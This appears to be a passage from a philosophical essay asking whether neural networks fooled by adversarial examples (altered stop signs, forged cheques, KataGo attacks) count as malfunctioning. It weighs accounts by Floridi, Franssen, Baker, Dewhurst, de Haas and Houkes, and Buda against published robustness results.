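Suppose a car drives past a stop sign because someone has put a sticker on the sign, and a mechanic then replaces the car's neural network with a fresh copy from the carmaker. If the camera takes the same picture again, the car will drive past the sign again, because the new copy has the same weights. Replacing a worn brake pad with a new one of the same model, however, would fix the problem. Floridi and colleagues' theory of faulty software depends on this difference.

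### Dysfunction and misfunction

They start with physical artefacts, which can go wrong by doing too little or by also doing something harmful. Doing too little is dysfunction. A particular artefact dysfunctions if and only if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than people can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable, because it usually starts the car but fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel. A cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective, because it leaves streaks.

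An item dysfunctions only if it performs worse than others of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction if it hits its target as often as other cheap dart guns do. Nor does a ballpoint pen with such a bad design that every copy writes poorly on most paper, since no copy is worse than its type. But Floridi and colleagues are reluctant to say that such pens function properly, because they do not do what a pen is for.

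An artefact misfunctions if it can do its job but also causes avoidable harm. For example, one model of camera took good pictures but could overheat and burn the photographer. A single artefact misfunctions if using it produces a side effect that gives people a reason not to use it and that normal artefacts of the same type do not produce. A whole type misfunctions if using it typically produces a harmful side effect that gives people a reason not to use it, and a comparable type with the same function could in principle avoid that effect. One model of gas cooker, for example, had no adequate heat shield and tended to scorch the floor beneath it. Repairing individual cookers would have been pointless, because they were all as their maker had designed them.

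This last condition, avoidability, explains why people say something is wrong with a car that squeals but not with one that merely emits exhaust fumes. The fumes do more harm, but a petrol engine cannot run without producing them, whereas a car can run without squealing. Floridi and colleagues count an effect as avoidable only if a comparably useful alternative is available without extraordinary effort. They add that exhaust fumes could count as a misfunction once clean cars are widely available at a similar cost.

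### Why no copy of a program is worse than the rest

In software, the type is the compiled program and a token is a single executable copy of it. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers, but writes one that adds them. Every copy adds, so none is less reliable than the others, and the only mistake is the programmer's. Floridi and colleagues blame the hardware if a scratched disc corrupts one instruction, and the compiler, itself a program with a design, if it mistranslates a correct program. They conclude that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction.

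Software cannot misfunction either, in the sense of having harmful side effects that normal copies lack. In 2008, an update to the online game EVE Online used a file called boot.ini, which was also the name of a file Windows needed to start, and several thousand computers then failed to start. The harm was a side effect, but there were no normal copies of the update to compare the harmful ones with.

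Floridi and colleagues allow that a type of software can misfunction in a loose sense. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever a user who has been typing in English switches to a language written from right to left and then indents the text. Another word processor with the same functions does not restart, so the fault is avoidable. They still doubt that this is a genuine malfunction, because one can always trace it to an error in the design or the specification.

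### What counts as a copy of a network

If a type is one set of trained weights, the argument applies directly to the stop-sign network. If a carmaker sends the same altered picture to every car it has sold, they will all return the same wrong label. No copy is worse than its type, so none dysfunctions, and the fault is in the design. Because the copies share the same weights, an attacker can also develop an altered picture on one car and use it against the whole fleet.

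If a memory fault changes some weights in one car's network, that car will mislabel pictures that the other cars label correctly. Engineers can detect the fault by running the same pictures on a second copy of the network.

The argument is harder to apply to some networks. If a network adds random noise to each picture as a defence, two copies may label the same picture differently. Neither dysfunctions, because both have the same probability of being right. But if copies in different cars keep learning after the sale, their weights diverge, and one copy may begin to miss signs that the others recognise. It seems more natural to say that the copies are all the same model and one has become worse than to say that every car now has its own type of network. On that view, the worse copy dysfunctions without any hardware fault.

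The type could also be a training recipe, which consists of a network design, a set of pictures and a training procedure. Floridi and colleagues allow a type to be a token of a more general type, so twenty networks trained by the same recipe from different random starting weights would each be a token of it. If one of them matches the others' test scores but misreads dark pictures twice as often, it dysfunctions as a product of that recipe. Learned networks can therefore dysfunction in more ways than handwritten programs can. Vulnerability to attack is not a dysfunction in this sense, though, because ordinary training produces it in nearly every network.

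A critic could compare the network with stop-sign detectors in general. Floridi and colleagues mention this option for a camera model whose copies all fail to take pictures. No copy dysfunctions as a copy of that model, but one could say that the model dysfunctions as a camera. By this standard, an ordinarily trained network dysfunctions if people can justifiably expect stop-sign detectors to withstand small changes to their input, which depends on how well other detectors withstand them.

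### A side effect or an incapacity

When an attack makes the network miss a stop sign, the failure looks like an incapacity because the network gives the wrong label. The overheating camera, by contrast, still produces the picture its owner wanted.

The carmaker might dispute this with an argument that Floridi and colleagues make about the camera. They say the camera does not dysfunction when it burns the photographer, because avoiding burns is a constraint on how it should do its job and not part of the job. If its function were to take pictures without hurting anyone, they argue, the list of harms to avoid would never end. The carmaker could likewise call resistance to attack a constraint and the wrong labels side effects.

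The two cases differ, however, because the network exists to label pictures correctly, and labelling an altered picture correctly is the same task in more circumstances. Including this in its function requires a statement of the conditions in which the network has to work, which every function needs, but not an endless list of harms.

Some attacks have something like a side effect. A car that mistakes a stop sign with stickers for a speed-limit sign might accelerate as well as fail to stop. Malik and colleagues could make a multimodal model produce captions of their choice. Giving strangers control over the output is a harm beyond the loss of the right answer. The word-processor example suggests that Floridi and colleagues would accept it as a side effect, since the restart also interrupts what the user is trying to do and occurs only after an unusual sequence of actions.

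If the failure is an incapacity, the network is badly designed but does not malfunction, like the ballpoint pen. If it is a side effect that a comparable network could avoid, the network misfunctions as a type. "Incapacity" better describes an ordinary missed sign. But avoidability still matters, because Floridi and colleagues distinguish a design that does not meet its specification from a specification that no design could meet. If no network could meet the carmaker's specification, the error is in the specification.

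### Reasons not to use a thing

Other philosophers define malfunction without comparing copies. Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts*, defines it by what people have reason to do. A drill malfunctions if some of its features give people a reason not to drill with it. A burnt-out iron malfunctions as an iron, although its owner may have a good reason to use it as a paperweight. The reason against using an artefact need not be conclusive, since a bank robber with a jammed gun may still expect to succeed by waving it about. Franssen also requires the circumstances to match the artefact's use plan, so a torch with flat batteries is useless for now but does not malfunction.

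Franssen does not discuss neural networks, but his definition implies that the handwriting reader malfunctions at the bank, even though every copy is equally bad. The bank has a reason not to read cheques with a network that forgers can fool. The makers of the note-sorting app have no such reason.

Floridi and colleagues object that this definition covers too much. Exhaust fumes are a reason not to drive a car, but they do not show that it malfunctions. Counting only decisive reasons would exclude too much, because a squeal is rarely a decisive reason to stop driving. The objection is serious for neural networks because they all make errors, and each kind of error gives somebody a reason not to use them. Every network would therefore malfunction all the time. Franssen would need a threshold to avoid this result. The performance of comparable networks could provide one, but then whether a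 network malfunctions would again depend on whether its errors were avoidable.

Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, defines a malfunction as a failure to perform the intended function when a competent operator tries to use the artefact under the conditions for which it was designed. The function must be physically possible, so a perpetual-motion machine that stops has not malfunctioned. A car that has run out of petrol has not malfunctioned either, nor has a computer that a two-year-old cannot operate.

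Baker lists defective design among the sources of malfunction, along with poor materials and damage. Her example is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in a collision. So on her definition, a failure can be both a malfunction and a design fault. If the company designed its reader for banks, we can infer that a forger who fools it has made it malfunction. This is less certain if the company sold the reader to banks but never thought about forgers, because Baker's definition does not settle whether an artefact is designed for the conditions its makers considered or for those they should have considered.

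Baker would look for the fault in the network's design, and so would Floridi and colleagues. They disagree about whether to call the network's failure a malfunction, which could matter to a buyer whose guarantee covers only malfunctions.

### Whether a computer can compute wrongly

The debate about software is part of a wider debate about miscomputation, in which a system computes incorrectly. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) classified errors in computing systems and concluded that malfunction, as philosophers of artefacts use the word, is only one type of miscomputation.

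Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that physical systems never miscompute. In his view, a physical system computes by transforming digits according to a rule, which its physical structure determines. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If it becomes too sensitive, it may start to output 1 whenever at least one input is 1, which makes it an OR gate. Dewhurst accepts that the gate has malfunctioned, but argues that it now follows the OR rule correctly. Likewise, when a programmer makes a mistake, the machine still follows the instructions it was given. Dewhurst therefore accepts that there are hardware problems and errors by the people who design, manufacture, program or use the machine, but not errors of computation.

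Dewhurst's view implies, though he does not say so, that any error in an attacked network lies in how people designed, trained or used it, since the network multiplies and adds exactly as its weights require and its hardware is sound. His remarks on malicious software support this inference. He holds that a computer infected with a virus either goes on computing perfectly well or stops computing, even though the virus changes its instructions, and an adversarial example does not change the instructions.

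Dewhurst also discusses an idea from Justin Garson's work on mental disorders. A child may become aggressive to cope with an abusive home and later, somewhere safer, be diagnosed with conduct disorder. Garson suggests that in many such cases nothing has malfunctioned, because the behaviour suited the environment in which it developed. Dewhurst sees design errors in the brain similarly. A network trained on unaltered pictures and then attacked fits this description well. But nobody planned the child's move, whereas a company that sells its reader to a bank chooses the new environment and could have trained the network for it.

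On Dewhurst's definition, no computer could compute wrongly, so the fact that the network computes correctly does not count in its favour or clear the carmaker. He agrees that people still need to explain what has gone wrong when a computer fails them. He discusses Tucker's proposal that a system miscomputes when what its physical structure makes it do differs from what it is supposed to do, given its history or its designer's intentions. By that definition, a network that reports a speed limit when it should report a stop sign has miscomputed. Dewhurst is willing to say that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation, so he and Tucker differ mainly about whether to use that word for this case.

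### Control over the software

Floridi and colleagues quickly conclude from the failure of every copy that a designer made an error. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, challenge this step and identify two assumptions behind it. The first, complete control, is that engineers fully determine a machine's behaviour through the software they write. The second, self-containedness, is that the software is a single unit that determines this behaviour by itself. They reply that modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and that many people and activities now contribute to making and running it. A program can therefore perform badly even if no hardware has failed and nobody has made a design error. De Haas's short summary (2025), *Can’t software malfunction?*, adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why it failed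 or who could have anticipated it.

De Haas and Houkes are writing about software in general, but both assumptions are even less plausible for neural networks. The engineer chooses the training pictures and the loss function, and gradient descent then sets millions of weights that she cannot inspect for faults. The output also depends on the camera, on the program that resizes its pictures, and perhaps on a network that another company had already trained. We can infer that de Haas and Houkes would accept that an attacked network can malfunction, possibly without anyone being fully to blame.

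Their argument weakens the claim that a shared failure always proves an error by the designer, though it does not show that any copy is worse than its type, because the same altered picture still gets the same wrong label in every car. The claim about designer error remains fairly strong for adversarial examples. Researchers have been publishing them since 2013, so an engineer can predict that some altered pictures will fool her network, even though she cannot predict which ones.

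Buda and colleagues object instead that de Haas and Houkes partly shift responsibility from some software engineers to others. In the EVE Online case, for example, the blame falls on Microsoft's engineers because Windows did not block the file's deletion.

### Errors in learned systems

Buda and colleagues designed their own classification of errors for learned systems. A design error is in the training sample or the training program. A prediction error is a label that differs from the true one. A justification error is a correct label that the system reached for a bad reason, as when a classifier identifies wolves by the snow behind them.

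They expressly class adversarial examples as prediction errors, which they regard as inevitable for three reasons. No classifier outperforms the others when averaged over all possible datasets. A network can only learn to approximate the right answers from a limited number of examples. Even someone who knew the true probabilities would make some errors, because the input does not always determine the label.

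These reasons show that every network will make some errors, but not that it has to fail under attack. The average over all possible datasets includes countless datasets with no pattern to learn, so it is of little use for judging how a network can perform on photographs of trucks. A truck usually remains recognisable after a change of eight brightness levels, so the network still has a right answer to find.

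Calling the failure a prediction error describes it but does not explain it. The other two categories can help, although Buda and colleagues do not apply them to this case. They divide design errors into mistakes, where parts of the design are inconsistent, and failures, where something is missing. A loss function that leaves out altered pictures would be a failure in this sense if the network needs to handle them. If the network relied on fragile features, many of its correct labels for ordinary pictures were already justification errors, a weakness that the test score did not show and the attack revealed.

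Their user-centred account is also stricter than it first seems, because the rule that only expressly forbidden uses count applies to just one kind of miscomputation, which they call pragmatic. An implementation miscomputation occurs when part of the system implements the designer's intentions badly, and the standard for accuracy is the truth about the world. The stop-sign network therefore miscomputes whenever it misses a sign, whether or not its specification mentions attacks. An instruction miscomputation occurs when the output conflicts with what the user asked for or knows, as when a user asks what is in a picture of a panda and a chatbot describes a dog.

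The example of the handwriting reader shows which of these accounts make the verdict depend on how the reader is used. The table assumes the company designed the reader for both customers.

| Account | Altered cheque at the bank | Altered note in the app | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and colleagues | Bad design, but no copy malfunctions | No fault | Inferred |
| Franssen | Malfunction | No malfunction | Inferred |
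| Baker | Malfunction caused by the design | No malfunction | Inferred |
| Dewhurst | Correct computation, human error | Correct computation | Inferred |
| de Haas and Houkes | Possible malfunction, perhaps with no single culprit | Unclear | Inferred |
| Buda and colleagues | Prediction error | Prediction error | Stated |

### Whether a sturdier network was available

Calling fragility a design fault is more convincing if the designers could have chosen a better design. Floridi and colleagues describe this alternative in two ways, which can lead to different results. When they discuss cars, they require a better design to be available without extraordinary effort. Their definition of a misfunctioning type requires only that one be possible in principle, and they apply it even to an imaginary world with a single word processor.

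The choice of reading affects how attacks on the Go program KataGo are classified. Wang and colleagues easily stopped KataGo from passing too early, so that weakness was avoidable on either reading. Human amateurs can defend against the ring attack, so a player without that weakness is possible in principle. But new adversaries still won many of their games against all three defences that Tseng and colleagues tried. Nobody could have supplied a comparable program without the weakness, so it was not avoidable on the stricter reading.

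The stricter reading is better for judging designers, because nobody can be blamed for failing to use a method that does not exist. It also makes the verdict depend on when the network was designed. When Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, no engineer could have obtained a network that resisted them well. By 2017, Mądry and colleagues had shown that training on attacked pictures helps considerably. With a budget of 8/255, their CIFAR-10 network trained in this way was 45.8% accurate under a 20-step attack, whereas the ordinary one was 3.5% accurate. On unaltered pictures, the network trained on attacked pictures was 87.3% accurate and the ordinary one 95.2%, so it made more than two and a half times as many errors.

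This training also takes more computing power. If developers attack each picture in seven steps, every adjustment of the weights takes eight gradient computations, seven to alter the picture and one to update the network, compared with one in ordinary training. The finished network takes no more computing power to run than an ordinary one of the same size, but developers usually need a larger network to get good results.

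In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) examined how much this method improves with more computing power. They measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 changes with network size and with the amount and quality of the training data, which included synthetic pictures. Their best network was about 74% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255, three percentage points above the previous record, and about 94% accurate on unaltered pictures. But they predict from their formulas that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%, and they consider it impractical to improve greatly on their result through scale alone.

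They also showed people some of the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. From the answers, they estimated that people would label about 90% of all the attacked pictures correctly. People would get the rest wrong because some attacks had changed these tiny pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. So even on CIFAR-10, a change of eight levels is not always harmless. Demanding 100% robust accuracy at this budget is a little like demanding perpetual motion, and by Baker's definition missing such a target is not a malfunction. The gap between 74% and 90% is different, because it consists of pictures that people can still label and the network cannot.

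The alternatives are weaker on larger photographs. Even the best of the attack-resistant ImageNet networks described earlier labelled little more than half of the pictures correctly under attack, even though the attacker's budget was half as large. LLaVA with a robust vision encoder was right only about a quarter of the time under Malik and colleagues' strongest attack. A designer in 2026 can therefore choose a network that resists attack much better than an ordinary one, but not as well as people do.

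Whether these networks are comparable alternatives depends on how often attacks occur. By the calculation used earlier for the bank, the two CIFAR-10 networks from 2017 break even when attackers supply about 16% of the pictures. For a more recent comparison, suppose an ordinary network labels 99% of unaltered pictures correctly and no attacked ones. It breaks even with Bartoldson and colleagues' best network at about 7%. Robust networks have become more competitive, but the ordinary network is still better and cheaper for the note-sorting app, where attacks hardly ever occur. Its fragility there is a drawback, like a petrol car's exhaust fumes, that nobody can yet remove without giving up something more useful.

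Forgeries are so costly that the bank could reasonably prefer a robust network even if attacks were much rarer. If the company knew this and sold the bank the ordinary network anyway, there is a strong case for calling the failure a design fault. No available network would have stopped every attack, but the company could have offered one that stopped many more, with a trade-off the bank would have accepted.

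The robust accuracies above are less relevant to stop signs, because they concern invisible changes, not stickers. Ford and colleagues also found that training against small changes can make a network much worse on pictures with altered contrast, and cars encounter fog, which lowers contrast, far more often than attackers. The carmaker could argue with some justification that no comparable network was available.

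The carmaker would find the rest of the braking system harder to defend. Adding a map of permanent stop signs does not make the network less accurate, and the map still shows a sign when a sticker covers half of it. The map would miss temporary and new signs, but the network could still detect most of those. If the carmaker could have added such a map at reasonable cost, letting the car rely on the network alone was an avoidable fault in the car's design, even if nobody could have built a better network.
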